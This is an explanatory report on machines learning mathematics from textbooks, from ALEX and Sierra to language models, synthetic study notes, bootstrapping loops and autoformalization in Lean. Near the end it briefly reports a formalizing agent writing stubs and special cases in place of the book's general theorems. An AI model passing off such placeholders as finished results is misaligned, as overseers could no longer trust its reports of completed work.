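# Can a machine teach itself mathematics from textbooks?

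## The question and the first programs that learned from a textbook

People learn mathematics partly from books and partly from practice. A textbook supplies definitions, worked examples and proofs, along with exercises that let readers test their understanding. Since the 1970s researchers have written computer programs that learn from the same material. The early ones worked from a few pages of school arithmetic or algebra. Later programs learn from a large part of all written mathematics, and many then practise by attempting problems, finding out which attempts succeeded, and changing as a result.

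Whether such a system can teach itself mathematics is several questions. Can it learn much from reading alone? Does practice add to that, or only make the system more reliable at what it already half knew? Does the result count as understanding? Would a machine that improved at mathematics this way speed up progress in AI more generally? Answering one of these does not settle the others. The early programs are a good place to begin because they are small enough to follow by hand.

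*Learning Procedures from Examples and by Doing* (Neves, 1985) described ALEX, a program that learned to solve linear equations from one chapter of a 1972 school algebra textbook. A linear equation is one like 3x - 4 = 0, where the unknown is multiplied by a number but never squared or raised to a higher power. The chapter contained worked examples, in which each line follows from the one above, and ALEX learned by comparing two lines at a time. Suppose the line after 3x - 4 = 0 is 3x = 4. The -4 has disappeared from the left side and a 4 has appeared on the right. Adding 4 to both sides would account for both changes. ALEX inferred this operation and stored an if-then rule, with some part of the first line as the "if" and the operation as the "then".

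A rule about the number 4 would be of little use on the next page, so the program also had to generalise. It dropped the particular number but kept its sign and the fact that a number stood there. The result was roughly the rule "if a side of the equation contains a subtracted number, add that number to both sides."

Textbooks skip steps, which makes the comparison harder. A book may print 2x - 4 = 10 and, directly below, 2x = 14. The full working has a line in between, 2x - 4 + 4 = 10 + 4, followed by two small sums. To connect such lines, Neves gave ALEX a second kind of rule, which he called a difference rule. It links an observed change to an operation that might have produced it. Here the -4 has vanished, so ALEX tries adding 4 to both sides. If the result, once simplified, matches the printed line, the guess was probably right.

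After the examples, ALEX moved on to the exercises. When it solved one, it produced a sequence of lines like those in a worked example, and it learned from them by applying the same comparison it had used on the book's. Nearly every system that practises mathematics today relies on some version of learning from its own solutions.

ALEX did not use the chapter's prose or the book's main explanatory device, an analogy between an equation and a balanced seesaw. It also made a mistake familiar to algebra teachers, dividing one term by a number when it should have divided the whole side. Given 2x + 6 = 10, a novice who makes this mistake halves the 2x and the 10 but not the 6, which gives x + 6 = 5 and x = -1 instead of x = 2. An example such as 2x = 14 could mislead a learner here, because its left side is a single term and dividing the term is the same as dividing the side. The seesaw analogy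 explains why the whole side must be divided, since halving everything on one end but only part of the load on the other would tip the seesaw.

*Learning Equation Solving Methods from Examples* describes LP, Silver's program from the same period, which partly captured such reasons. Like Neves's program, LP compared consecutive lines of worked examples, but on harder equations. Unlike Neves's, it treated the whole example as a plan and recorded the purpose of each step as well as its effect.

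### What schoolchildren take from the lesson

ALEX looked at the sums and skipped the explanations, and the psychologist Kurt VanLehn thought that real pupils do much the same. *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) sets out his theory of how children learn written arithmetic and describes Sierra, a program that implements it.

To subtract 109 from 365, a pupil has to borrow from the tens column, because 9 is larger than 5, and the answer is 256. Some pupils consistently borrow from the leftmost column instead, and get 166. Nobody teaches them to do this, but every subtraction course that VanLehn knew of introduced borrowing on two-column problems such as 65 - 19, where the column next to the units is also the leftmost column. These examples fit both rules, so pupils who generalise from them have to guess which rule is right, and some guess wrong.

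In a two-column problem, a teacher would naturally call the place to borrow from "the tens column". If these pupils had learned from the teacher's words, a child who had picked up that phrase would keep borrowing from the tens even when the difficulty arose in the hundreds. VanLehn reports that nobody has ever seen a child do this.

Sierra made this reasoning testable. It had two halves, a learner and a solver. The learner took one lesson at a time, coded as worked examples and exercises, together with the procedure it had built so far, and produced one or more extended procedures that agreed with every example in the lesson. After each lesson the solver took a subtraction test, because real pupils also take tests partway through a course. If its procedure got stuck, the solver made a makeshift repair and carried on, as children do. Sierra could thus predict wrong answers digit for digit.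 For example, a child who has not yet learned to borrow from a zero may work out 305 - 109 by skipping the step that fails, which gives 206 instead of 196.

VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, compared the theory's predictions with tests from 1,147 pupils in the second to fifth grades, among whom he and his colleagues had found 76 distinct systematic errors. The theory predicted 49 errors. Of these, 25 occurred in the data, or 33% of the 76; 17 were plausible but nobody had yet observed them; and 7 were so strange that VanLehn doubted any child would ever make them. He also gave a higher figure, 85%, but this is an estimate of how well the best possible theory of this type might do, and no program achieved it. It counts the errors (66 out of 78, after two more were found) that can be described using visible features of the sum, such as "the top digit is zero",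 because a pupil could have learned these from examples. VanLehn himself called this reasoning weak.

VanLehn's evidence about the role of words is limited. He had built a full theory only for learning from examples, and he derived the predictions of its rivals informally. His evidence also consists of errors, so it bears most directly on pupils who went wrong. He argued that the successful pupils need not have learned by listening, because generalising from examples also leads to the correct procedure whenever the pupil guesses well, and so no second mechanism is needed to explain success. This is a reasonable appeal to simplicity, but it does not rule out that those pupils learned from what they were told. VanLehn also cites Badre, who in 1972, before ALEX, had written a program that read a fourth-grade arithmetic textbook, including the prose. Badre searched for a textbook that stated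 the rules of addition and subtraction in general terms and could not find one. The books were nearly all examples and exercises because their readers could barely read, and his program too learned mostly by generalising from the examples.

Analogies fared no better than explanations. Teachers often introduce borrowing with coins, trading a dime for ten pennies, much as Neves's textbook used a seesaw. Pupils who understood the analogy should know to break a dollar when they meet a zero, but many don't. Only one of the 1,147 pupils made an error that seemed to come from the coins. VanLehn mentions interviews by Resnick in which some children knew how objects such as coins or blocks stand for written numbers, and had mastered the arithmetic with the objects, but could not connect it with the written procedure. They made the connection easily once somebody walked them through both procedures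 in parallel, step by step.

VanLehn still thought words could help. A learner can draw indefinitely many generalisations from any set of examples, and needs some guide to which are worth considering. When a teacher says that 6 is "too large" to take from 3, the child learns that the sizes of the digits matter, and not, for instance, whether one is double the other, even though the teacher hasn't stated the rule for borrowing. VanLehn also admitted that his theory was a mediocre account of what happens from one second to the next in a classroom, where there is a great deal of talk and pupils sometimes grasp a point without seeing an example. His pupils were also poor readers learning a fixed routine. A reader who can follow a page of argument and wants to know why a theorem is true may learn quite differently.

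### Where the knowledge comes from

Any learner needs a guide, not only a child. A learner that can join any cases together with "or" can always summarise its examples perfectly by listing them: the answer is this for the first equation, or that for the second, and so on. Such a list doesn't help with the next equation. To generalise usefully, the learner must prefer some generalisations to others before it sees the evidence, a preference that researchers call a bias. VanLehn based part of Sierra's bias on how teachers divide up a course, by building in the assumption that a lesson adds at most one new branch to a procedure.

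ALEX's biases were more specialised. One made it keep a number's sign whenever it kept the number in a rule. Neves conceded, in a passage that VanLehn quotes, that there was "no good rationale for this other than it works". Because its biases were so finely tuned to algebra, ALEX could learn a workable rule from a single example. VanLehn suggested that it might be a better model of somebody relearning algebra than of somebody learning it for the first time. Some of ALEX's knowledge came from Neves rather than from the textbook or practice, which affects how much credit its learning deserves.

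So any system of this kind raises the question of what it learned from the text, what it already had, and what it got elsewhere. It is also unclear how much practice contributed. ALEX could study its own solutions, but a solution produced by its existing rules might contain nothing new, or might contain an old mistake. A fair test would compare the system's performance before and after practice, on problems it had not practised. Even if practice did help, the result could be understanding or a longer list of rules, and the test would not settle which.

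VanLehn illustrates that last distinction with a recipe for gravy. A novice cook knows the recipe as a series of steps. An expert knows that some of the steps make a thickener, and so can use cornstarch when the flour runs out, or work out why the sauce is lumpy. Both may make good gravy, and the difference shows only when something changes or goes wrong.

VanLehn tried a version of this on arithmetic. He gave five adults, all competent at sums, nine tasks that forced them to redesign a familiar procedure, for instance by adding from left to right. One could do none of them, and the others could do some but not all. Five people are too few to establish much, and VanLehn called the results equivocal, but they suggest that people can get correct answers for years with only a partial grasp of why the procedure works.

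A good explanation doesn't guarantee a grasp of the procedure either. Some children in Resnick's interviews explained borrowing in much the same words as a teacher would, then made systematic errors when they had to borrow. The opposite happened with adults in a game where they had to infer a faulty procedure from examples of its output. They could often reproduce the fault exactly, but their descriptions of it bore little resemblance to what they were doing.

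In this report, a system understands a piece of mathematics to the extent that it can use the ideas in unfamiliar cases, explain them correctly, and notice its own errors. This working definition was chosen because one can test for it, and it leaves open what philosophers' theories of understanding would add. By this standard, ALEX understood little. It could solve new equations of a familiar type, but it could not explain its solutions and did not recognize that dividing a single term was an error.

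### Language models, verifiers and proof assistants

The systems that now learn mathematics from text differ from ALEX in almost every part. Most are language models. A language model is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers) trained to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. Given "2x - 4 = 10, so 2x =", the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and a good model puts most of the probability on 14. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually comes next, its penalty is -log p, which is close to zero when p is close to one and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Training adjusts the numbers to lower the average penalty. To write text, the model picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats.

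The first stage of training is pretraining, in which the model does this over a very large body of text, including textbooks, research papers, web pages and computer programs. The result is a base model. Nobody has yet rewarded it for solving problems, but it can solve some because it has learned how texts continue, and mathematical texts often continue with correct mathematics. Unlike ALEX, it does not skip the prose. It receives both the description of the seesaw and the equation as tokens, and has to predict both.

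Practice usually means reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make rewarded attempts more likely. The verifier is whatever decides whether an attempt is correct. It may be a computer program, an answer key, a person or another model, and some of these are much more trustworthy than others. An answer key, for example, can confirm that x = 7 but not that the working makes sense.

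The strictest verifier that mathematics has is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in its own formal language. The best known is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. Here is the step that the algebra book skipped, as a Lean theorem with a one-line proof:

```lean
theorem step (x : Int) (h : 2 * x - 4 = 10) : 2 * x = 14 := by
  omega
```

The top line is the claim that, for any integer x, if 2x - 4 = 10 (the assumption h), then 2x = 14. The word `omega` on the next line runs Lean's built-in procedure for linear arithmetic on whole numbers, which constructs a detailed proof. The kernel, a small part of the proof assistant, then checks that proof. Nobody has to trust `omega`, because the kernel would reject a bad proof if a fault in `omega` produced one. People do have to trust the kernel, which is why its designers keep it small. If the theorem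 instead went from 2x + 6 = 10 to x + 6 = 5, the novice's step, the kernel would accept no proof of it.

Lean's kernel confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the textbook's author meant, and translating prose into formal statements is itself difficult. The check also does not show whether a result is worth having. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35. A machine that practised against Lean alone could prove true statements indefinitely without learning anything that a mathematician would care about.

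### Bootstrapping

A model and a verifier together make bootstrapping possible. Bootstrapping is a loop in which a system improves by training on its own output, filtered by some check. Let M be the model at the start of a round. M makes an attempt a at each problem p, and the check V returns 1 if the pair (p, a) passes and 0 if it fails. Training on the passing pairs yields a new model M′. The loop counts as bootstrapping only if M′ does better than M, and the convincing test is on problems the loop never used. Learning from more books written by people is ordinary learning, not bootstrapping.

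Such a loop needs a source of problems, a way to attempt them, a way to check the attempts, and an update that uses the passing attempts to change the system. The problems have to be of roughly the right difficulty, because the model has nothing to train on if it fails them all and little left to learn if it solves them all easily. The attempts also have to vary somewhat, or the model will only rehearse what it already does.

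ALEX had most of this on a small scale. The textbook supplied the problems, ALEX's stored rules produced the attempts, and the update consisted of drawing new rules from its own solutions. Learning this way depends heavily on checking those solutions. If the novice's solution of 2x + 6 = 10, with its x = -1, enters the training material, the program will learn its own mistake as though it were a worked example from the book. Substituting the answer back into the equation easily prevents this, because 2(-1) + 6 is 4, not 10.

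## What a language model gains by reading mathematics

ALEX learned from a chapter by comparing one line with the next. A language model goes through the same chapter guessing each token before it sees it, and the penalty for bad guesses is the only instruction it gets. For a text of n tokens x₁, …, xₙ, the average penalty is

L(θ) = −(1/n) · [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

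Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes, and each p is the probability the model assigns to the actual next token, given everything before it.

Take one line of a proof: "If m = 2k + 3, then m² = 4k² + 12k + 9." Suppose a half-trained model has read as far as "m² =" and gives the remaining tokens these (invented) probabilities:

| Next token | 4 | k² | + | 12 | k | + | 9 |
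|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Penalty | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.39 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 |

The 12 accounts for about 71% of the total penalty. The plus signs add almost nothing, because expansions like this nearly always have plus signs in those positions, but the 12 depends on the value of m. If training raises the probability of the 12 to 0.9, the total falls from 1.95 to 0.67.

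A model can correctly predict the 12 in (2k + 3)² = 4k² + 12k + 9 in two ways. It can reproduce the expansion from elsewhere in its training text, or it can learn to compute 2 × 2 × 3. The loss is the same either way. Copying is often the right method, as when the next line of a proof repeats 2k + 3 from an earlier line. But no collection of texts can list every expansion, so over a large enough body of mathematics, a model that computes will get a lower loss than one that only copies.

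Addition gives some evidence that a language model does learn to compute. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, found that their largest model got over 80% of ten-digit additions right. There are nearly 10²⁰ pairs of ten-digit numbers, so only a tiny fraction of them can have appeared in its training data. With eighteen-digit numbers, accuracy fell to somewhere over 20%. If the model had the same small, independent chance of error on each digit, 80% at ten digits would imply about 67% at eighteen. Whatever procedure the model had learned did not extend to longer numbers as the schoolbook method does.

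### Reading by the billion tokens

Lewkowycz and colleagues built the model in that test, Google's Minerva, from PaLM, a family of general language models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. They trained the PaLM models further on 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and scientific papers, keeping the formulas intact. Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Llemma*, did much the same with Code Llama, a model for writing programs, and released both the finished models and their 55 billion tokens of papers, web pages and mathematical code. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, collected more text. They trained a simple classifier to recognise mathematical web pages, ran it over a large public crawl of the web, and used what it found to improve the classifier. After four rounds they had 35.5 million pages, or 120 billion tokens.

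All three teams tested their models on MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, with 5,000 set aside for testing. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes out a solution, and the score depends only on the final answer. The gains from reading were large. The last row of the table shows results for a small model that Shao and colleagues used to try out their corpus.

| Model | Parameters | Mathematical corpus | MATH before | MATH after |
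|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva | 8 billion | 38.5 billion tokens | 1.5% | 14.1% |
| Minerva | 62 billion | 38.5 billion tokens | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Minerva | 540 billion | 38.5 billion tokens | 8.8% | 33.6% |
| Llemma | 7 billion | 55 billion tokens | 4.5% | 18.0% |
| Llemma | 34 billion | 55 billion tokens | 12.2% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek trial model | 1.3 billion | 120 billion tokens | 3.0% | 13.6% |

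The DeepSeekMath base model, with 7 billion parameters, reached 36.2% before any reinforcement learning, slightly above the largest Minerva, which has 77 times as many parameters.

What the model reads matters a good deal. Shao and colleagues trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter model separately on several corpora. MathPile, which is more than 85% research papers, raised the MATH score from 3.0% to only 3.3%, while a corpus of ordinary mathematical web pages that was not much larger raised it to 8.9%. They concluded that research papers brought no notable improvement on any of their tests. One plausible reason is that papers leave out whatever their readers can fill in, while homework-help pages write it out. But the tests ranged from primary school to college level, so they could easily have missed whatever the papers did teach. Training on code first helped a little. A model trained on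 400 billion tokens of code and then on mathematics scored 15.3% on MATH, against 14.4% when the first stage was general text.

The models probably did not memorise the answers wholesale, although test problems do get into training data, which researchers call contamination. Azerbayev and colleagues found that about 7% of the MATH test problems shared a run of 30 words or symbols with a document in their corpus. They inspected 100 of these matches by hand, and in 50 of them the document also gave the correct answer. But the larger Llemma model did no better on the overlapping problems. At the hardest level, it solved 6.1% of those and 6.4% of the rest. Lewkowycz and colleagues changed the wording or the numbers in twenty problems that Minerva could solve, and saw no clear drop in accuracy. Twenty problems is a small sample, and a search for identical runs of words misses paraphrases, but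 these checks would probably have revealed wholesale memorisation.

A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning. Lewkowycz and colleagues read a sample of solutions by the 62-billion-parameter Minerva and found that about 8% of those with the right answer used faulty or incomplete steps. At the hardest level, the share was 30%.

So reading alone took models from solving almost none of these problems to solving about a third. "Reading alone" is slightly generous, because the web pages are full of solved exercises, which record other people's practice. These scores are also several years old, and a later base model's score would be harder to interpret. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) lists several small models trained on textbooks and exercises written by other language models, and a score after such training partly measures the ability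 of the model that wrote the material.

### Why a single book teaches so little

Language models read far more than any student does. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a 13-year-old has learned from under 100 million tokens of language, while the leading open models of the time were trained on 15 trillion, at least 150,000 times as much. The gap is narrower for mathematics but still very large. Someone who read a 100,000-token textbook every week for sixty years would read 312 million tokens, and the DeepSeekMath corpus is nearly 400 times that size. The comparison is a bit unfair to the model, since a student also has teachers, diagrams, exercises and a brain shaped by evolution. Even so, something about next-token training makes poor use of each page.

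Yang and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a new area of mathematics recorded only in a few textbooks. A language model learns linear algebra easily because textbooks, lecture notes, forum discussions and programs that use it express each idea in hundreds of different ways. In the new area, each idea would be expressed in only one way. Training on the books once changes the model's parameters only slightly, while training on them many times teaches it to reproduce the sentences but not necessarily to use them. Researchers have found, for instance, that a model trained on "A is B" may fail when a question requires "B is A".

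Yang and colleagues tested this on 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, with multiple-choice questions that the model had to answer without access to the texts. The texts ranged from science fiction to journalism and included no mathematics. Llama 3 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, initially scored 39.5%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its score fell after further training on the texts themselves. Yang and colleagues suggest that heavy training on such a narrow set of texts may have damaged the model's general command of English.

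The remedy, EntiGraph, uses a language model to list the important people, places and concepts in a text. The model then takes them two or three at a time and writes a passage on how they are related in that text. For a linear algebra book, one passage might explain how vectors relate to linear spaces. EntiGraph expanded the original 1.3 million tokens to 455 million, and Llama 3's score rose to 56.2% after training on them. Plain paraphrasing helped much less, and its benefit faded as the number of paraphrases grew.

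The notes help even though they contain no facts from outside the books. Yang and colleagues explain why with a toy model. Suppose a book mentions V things and states each possible link between two of them with probability λ/V, and a reader learns only the stated links. If the book links A to B and B to C but not A to C, a note about A and C supplies the missing link. Notes can therefore fill in every pair connected by a chain of stated links, and no others. In a large book with λ = 2, where each thing has about two stated links to others, that is roughly 63% of all pairs. For V = 1,000, the book itself states only 0.2% of them.

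In mathematics, nearly everything worth knowing follows from what the book states, so this limit is very high. But a simple search finds each chain in the toy model, whereas finding a proof may take years. Notes of this kind can spell out the easy consequences of a textbook, but the toy model gives no reason to expect that they can also spell out the hard ones.

Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the notebook, and GPT-4 is a much stronger model than the one that learned from it. This might have added knowledge from outside the texts, although GPT-4 scored only 51.3% on the questions without the texts, less than the weaker model scored after training.

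Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, let the model decide how to study. The model proposes strategies suited to a given document, such as making a timeline for a piece of history or writing questions to answer from memory. It then applies each strategy separately, and the results become training text. The main test consisted of 3,449 obscure factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 8B scored 16% after repeated training on the relevant articles, 26% with paraphrases, 48% with machine-written questions and answers, and 66% with Active Reading. The question-and-answer material contained the tested facts slightly more often than the Active Reading texts did, so Lin and colleagues attribute Active Reading's higher score to the greater variety of its texts.

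In their experiments, study material from a 70-billion-parameter model helped the small model slightly less than material it had written itself (62% against 66%). A weak model can apparently write its own study material without losing much, at least when the task is to remember facts.

The gains were fragile, though. As the researchers added other Wikipedia articles to the training set, recall of the original ones dropped sharply, even while the set was still under 2% of Wikipedia. The errors were near misses. For example, one model, asked who won an award in 2010, named someone who had won it in another year. Recall recovered when the researchers increased the size of the training steps and mixed in a lot of ordinary pretraining text. They could not explain why the ordinary text helped.

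### Filling in the missing steps

A good reader of mathematics fills in the steps a book leaves out. When a book goes from 2x - 4 = 10 straight to 2x = 14, the reader sees that 4 was added to both sides. Ruan and colleagues tried to help a language model learn from this kind of missing reasoning. They cut mathematical web pages into short passages and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, write the background knowledge and reasoning that each passage left out, which they call latent thoughts. Then they trained a small model of 1.1 billion parameters on the passages and thoughts together. They sometimes put the thoughts before the passage, so that the model learned to use them, and sometimes after, so that it learned to infer them from the passage.

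The small model scored 5.7% on MATH when trained on the raw pages alone, 19.4% with step-by-step paraphrases, and 25.4% with the latent thoughts. Much of this gain came from GPT-4o-mini, which could already solve the problems. The more interesting experiment is therefore the one in which Ruan and colleagues used only a small amount of GPT-4o-mini's material to get the small model started.

In that version, the small model writes several candidate thoughts Z for each passage X, and the method chooses among them, favouring thoughts that are plausible in themselves and make the passage easy to predict. This follows from Bayes' rule, which makes the probability of a thought given its passage proportional to p(Z) · p(X | Z). The model trains on the chosen thoughts, writes new ones, and repeats the process. Its scores on MATH rose for at least three rounds, and it did better with more candidates.

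This is bootstrapping, with the author's next sentence used to check the model's thoughts. It is a clever source of feedback because every book already contains it. But it is a weak check, because a wrong thought that happens to lead to the right sentence will pass, and so will a thought that makes a misprint easier to predict.

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) turned next-token prediction into a reasoning exercise. The model reads a text up to some point, writes out its reasoning, and guesses the next token. Reinforcement learning rewards the attempt with 1 if the guess matches the text and 0 if not. They used 4,428 competition problems with their solutions and skipped the tokens that were easy to guess. The method takes a lot of compute because each trained token requires eight attempts, and an attempt can run to thousands of tokens.

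The starting model had 14 billion parameters. When guessing directly, it correctly predicted 41.6% of the easier test tokens and 20.4% of the hardest. After the new training, and with time to reason, it correctly predicted 45.1% and 23.8%. Its score on 200 separate reasoning questions rose from 51.2% to 56.3%, a difference of about ten questions.

The comparison with plain reading showed a much larger difference. Dong and colleagues gave the same starting model ordinary next-token training on the same competition solutions, and its score on the 200 questions fell to 10.7%. The starting model had already learned to write long, exploratory working from the output of a stronger reasoning model. Published solutions are short and tidy, and training on them probably taught the model to write that way too, leaving out working it needed. This is one experiment with one set of settings, but it shows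 that training on good mathematics can make a model worse at mathematics.

A reward of 1 or 0 wastes information, because a thought can help without leading to the right guess. *RLP* (2025) instead rewards a thought for how much it improves the prediction, measured as the log-probability of the true token with the thought minus its log-probability without it. If a thought raises the probability of the 12 in the earlier example from 0.25 to 0.9, its reward is log(0.9/0.25), or about 1.28. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) describes a variant in which the model reasons about the next segment of text rather than a single token. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that if the model predicts without reasoning first, this kind of training becomes much like standard next-token training.

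The last method, SEAL, gives the model the most control over its own training. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced it. The model writes a "self-edit", which contains training material for itself and settings such as the size of the training steps. A copy of the model trains on the self-edit and then takes a test. Self-edits that lead to a correct answer earn a reward, so the model gradually learns to write better ones. A self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, but *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that SEAL keeps the update procedure fixed and lets the model choose only the material and the settings.

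One trial of SEAL used puzzles from ARC, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. A model with a billion parameters solved none of the held-out puzzles without training on its own edits. Self-edits succeeded 20% of the time before reinforcement learning and 72.5% after it. The test had only eight puzzles, with five self-edits for each, so these percentages are 8 and 29 successes out of 40. The researchers had also picked only puzzles that the model could solve under the best settings. Unlike a student's note-taking, SEAL takes a lot of computation, because judging a single page of notes means training a copy of the model on it and then giving the copy a test, which somebody has to supply.

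### A book in the weights and a book in the prompt

All these methods are meant to get a text into the model's parameters, also called its weights. A much simpler way to have a model use a book is to put the book, or the relevant pages, into the prompt along with the question. Each prediction can then draw on the exact wording of a definition, as in an open-book exam. But the parameters don't change, so the model keeps nothing from the book after the conversation ends.

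Yang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both compared the two. FinanceBench, in the last row, consists of questions about companies' financial reports.

| Test | No text | Text in the weights | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles and short books (Yang and colleagues) | 39.5% | 56.2% | 60.4% |
| Obscure Wikipedia facts (Lin and colleagues) | 7.4% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| FinanceBench (Lin and colleagues) | 6.0% | 26.8% | 44.4% |

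On the Wikipedia questions, the small model now does as well after training on the articles as it does with them in its prompt. That is a weak standard, because the small model made poor use of the articles in its prompt. A 70-billion-parameter model given the same articles got 90.6%. Stronger models also gain more from having the text in the other test, which covers articles and short books. GPT-4's score there rose from 51.3% without the text to 86.1% with it.

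Training a model on texts still has advantages over putting passages in its prompt. The trained model doesn't need to find the right page first, and it can combine information from different texts. After training on the notes from EntiGraph, Llama could compare a journalist's article on dentistry with his article on a film, although no single note had covered both. Training also helped when the relevant passages were in the prompt, where the model reached 62.6%, compared with 60.4% for the passages alone.

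The FinanceBench row is probably the best guide for mathematics, because many of its questions require reasoning or calculation as well as facts. On the full set, the model that had studied the reports scored only about 60% as high as the same model with access to the reports. The relative gap was smaller on questions that only asked for a piece of information from the reports, where the model that had studied them scored 66.2% against 84.7%, or about 78% as high. Exercises at the end of a textbook chapter usually require reasoning or calculation too, since their answers are not printed in the chapter.

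## Turning textbook prose into proofs a computer can check

A language model that writes notes on a textbook, or guesses at the reasoning the author left out, has no sure way to tell which of its notes are true. A proof assistant could check them, but only after somebody has rewritten the book in the proof assistant's language. This rewriting, called formalization, is slow when people do it. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, took over 20 person-years.

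In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, wrote that people were very unlikely to formalize much of mathematics by hand in the coming decades. He proposed that an AI system should learn to do it instead, a task called autoformalization.

A machine could skip the prose and practise on formal statements alone, but it would need statements worth proving, and nobody knows how to define "worth proving" for a computer. The mathematical literature records what people found worth proving, and nearly all of it is prose. Szegedy also worried that a machine that invented its own definitions would produce an alien mathematics that nobody could read.

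He also argued that learning to translate and prove together would be easier than learning either alone. A better prover can bridge larger gaps in a textbook's argument and so confirm more translations, and it has more statements to work on as the translator improves. In the simplest form of this training loop, a translator proposes several formal versions of a sentence, a prover tries to prove or refute each one, and the translator trains on a version that turns out to be true but not trivially so. The published version of the paper, Szegedy (2020), describes the ideal as a system that teaches itself from unlabelled text with very little human help.

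Szegedy listed four ways in which this could fail:

1. The first translator is too weak to get the loop started.
2. The filter lets mistranslations through, the translator trains on them, and its translations get steadily worse.
3. The translator produces many statements that the prover can never confirm, and progress stalls.
4. The system masters one field of mathematics and cannot cross into the next.

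He expected direct translation to be too brittle to work, because mathematical prose depends on definitions that may be many pages away or in a different book. He proposed instead to turn an image of the page into a list of numbers that roughly represented its meaning, then search outwards from known theorems for a true statement with a similar list of numbers.

Szegedy nonetheless predicted that machines would surpass people in general reasoning within a decade, by about 2029, and that the best route was to build a superhuman mathematician first, through autoformalization. Josef Urban, another early advocate, had been more cautious. He recalls in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (2026) that in 2014 his conservative estimate for usable autoformalization was 25 years.

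### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Szegedy's worry about mistranslation arises because a proof assistant's kernel cannot check faithfulness, which is whether a formal statement says what the book said.

Many textbooks state that "for every natural number n, there is a prime number greater than n." Here are two attempts to translate this sentence into Lean using Mathlib, the large library of mathematics that Lean's users have built.

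```lean
theorem faithful (n : Nat) : ∃ p : Nat, n < p ∧ Nat.Prime p :=
  Nat.exists_infinite_primes (n + 1)

theorem unfaithful (n : Nat) : ∃ p : Nat, n < p → Nat.Prime p :=
  ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero n)⟩
```

The two statements differ by one symbol. The first uses ∧ ("and") and means that there is a number p that is greater than n and is prime. Its proof cites Euclid's theorem, which Mathlib already contains. The second uses → ("if … then") and means that there is a number p such that, if p is greater than n, then p is prime. Taking p = 0 proves this, because zero is never greater than n, and logic counts an if-then statement as true when its "if" part is false. The kernel accepts both proofs, although the second would work for any other property in place of "prime".

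A definition elsewhere in the file can also make a statement unfaithful. If an earlier line had defined "prime" to mean "odd", the first theorem would look right but mean something much weaker.

Szegedy suggested several ways to filter out mistranslations. The system could throw out statements that are false or suspiciously long, or translate each one back into prose and compare it with the original. It could also try to prove a statement without the results the book says are needed, since a statement that is easy to prove without them is probably a mistranslation. This last test would catch the proof with p = 0. He still called the filtering one of the weakest points of his proposal.

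The loop can make the translator better or worse, depending on how good its prover and filter are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a translator produces 100 formal statements, of which 40 are faithful, 30 are false, and 30 are unfaithful but easy to prove. A weak prover proves 12 of the faithful statements, none of the false ones and 27 of the easy ones. The loop keeps these 39 statements, of which only 31% are faithful, down from 40% of the original 100. Training on them would probably make the translator worse. If a stronger prover proves 36 of the faithful statements, the faithful share of those kept rises to 57%. Alternatively, even with the weak prover, a triviality test that removes 24 of the 27 easy statements raises the share to 80%.

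Mistranslations harm the prover less, because a proof of the wrong statement is still a valid proof. Training on it wastes time but doesn't teach the prover false mathematics.

### Whole textbooks

In 2022 Yuhuai Wu, Szegedy and others found that a language model could translate about a quarter of a set of competition problems perfectly into the language of Isabelle, another proof assistant. By late 2025, researchers were giving whole textbooks to agents, which are language models that can run programs, edit files and keep working over many rounds. These agents translate directly from text, an approach Szegedy thought too brittle. But an agent can look up a definition, try a formal version, read the proof assistant's error message and try again, which removes much of the brittleness.

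Urban's project is the simplest. He had a single agent formalize the 241 pages of general topology in a textbook by James Munkres, using a little-known proof assistant called Megalodon. Whenever the agent stopped, a script sent it the same short prompt to reread its instructions and continue. Urban estimates that this happened 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks.

The hardest theorem in his account is the Tietze extension theorem, which gives conditions under which a continuous function on part of a space can be extended to all of it. Munkres's proof adds up an infinite series of functions and relies on facts about convergence that the book had not yet covered. The agent worked out the first twelve terms one at a time, producing about 6,000 lines of no use to the final proof, before it went back and formalized the missing facts. The finished proof runs to more than 10,000 lines. Urban also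 found the agent writing stubs and special cases where the book had general statements. This is dangerous in a long project because the agent may later use them as if they were the full results.

A system called M2F turned 300 pages of analysis textbooks into about 40,000 lines of Lean. It translated all the statements first, then filled in the proofs in parallel. Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Textbook Formalization*, point out that Mathlib already covers much of that material and that people had to review every theorem statement.

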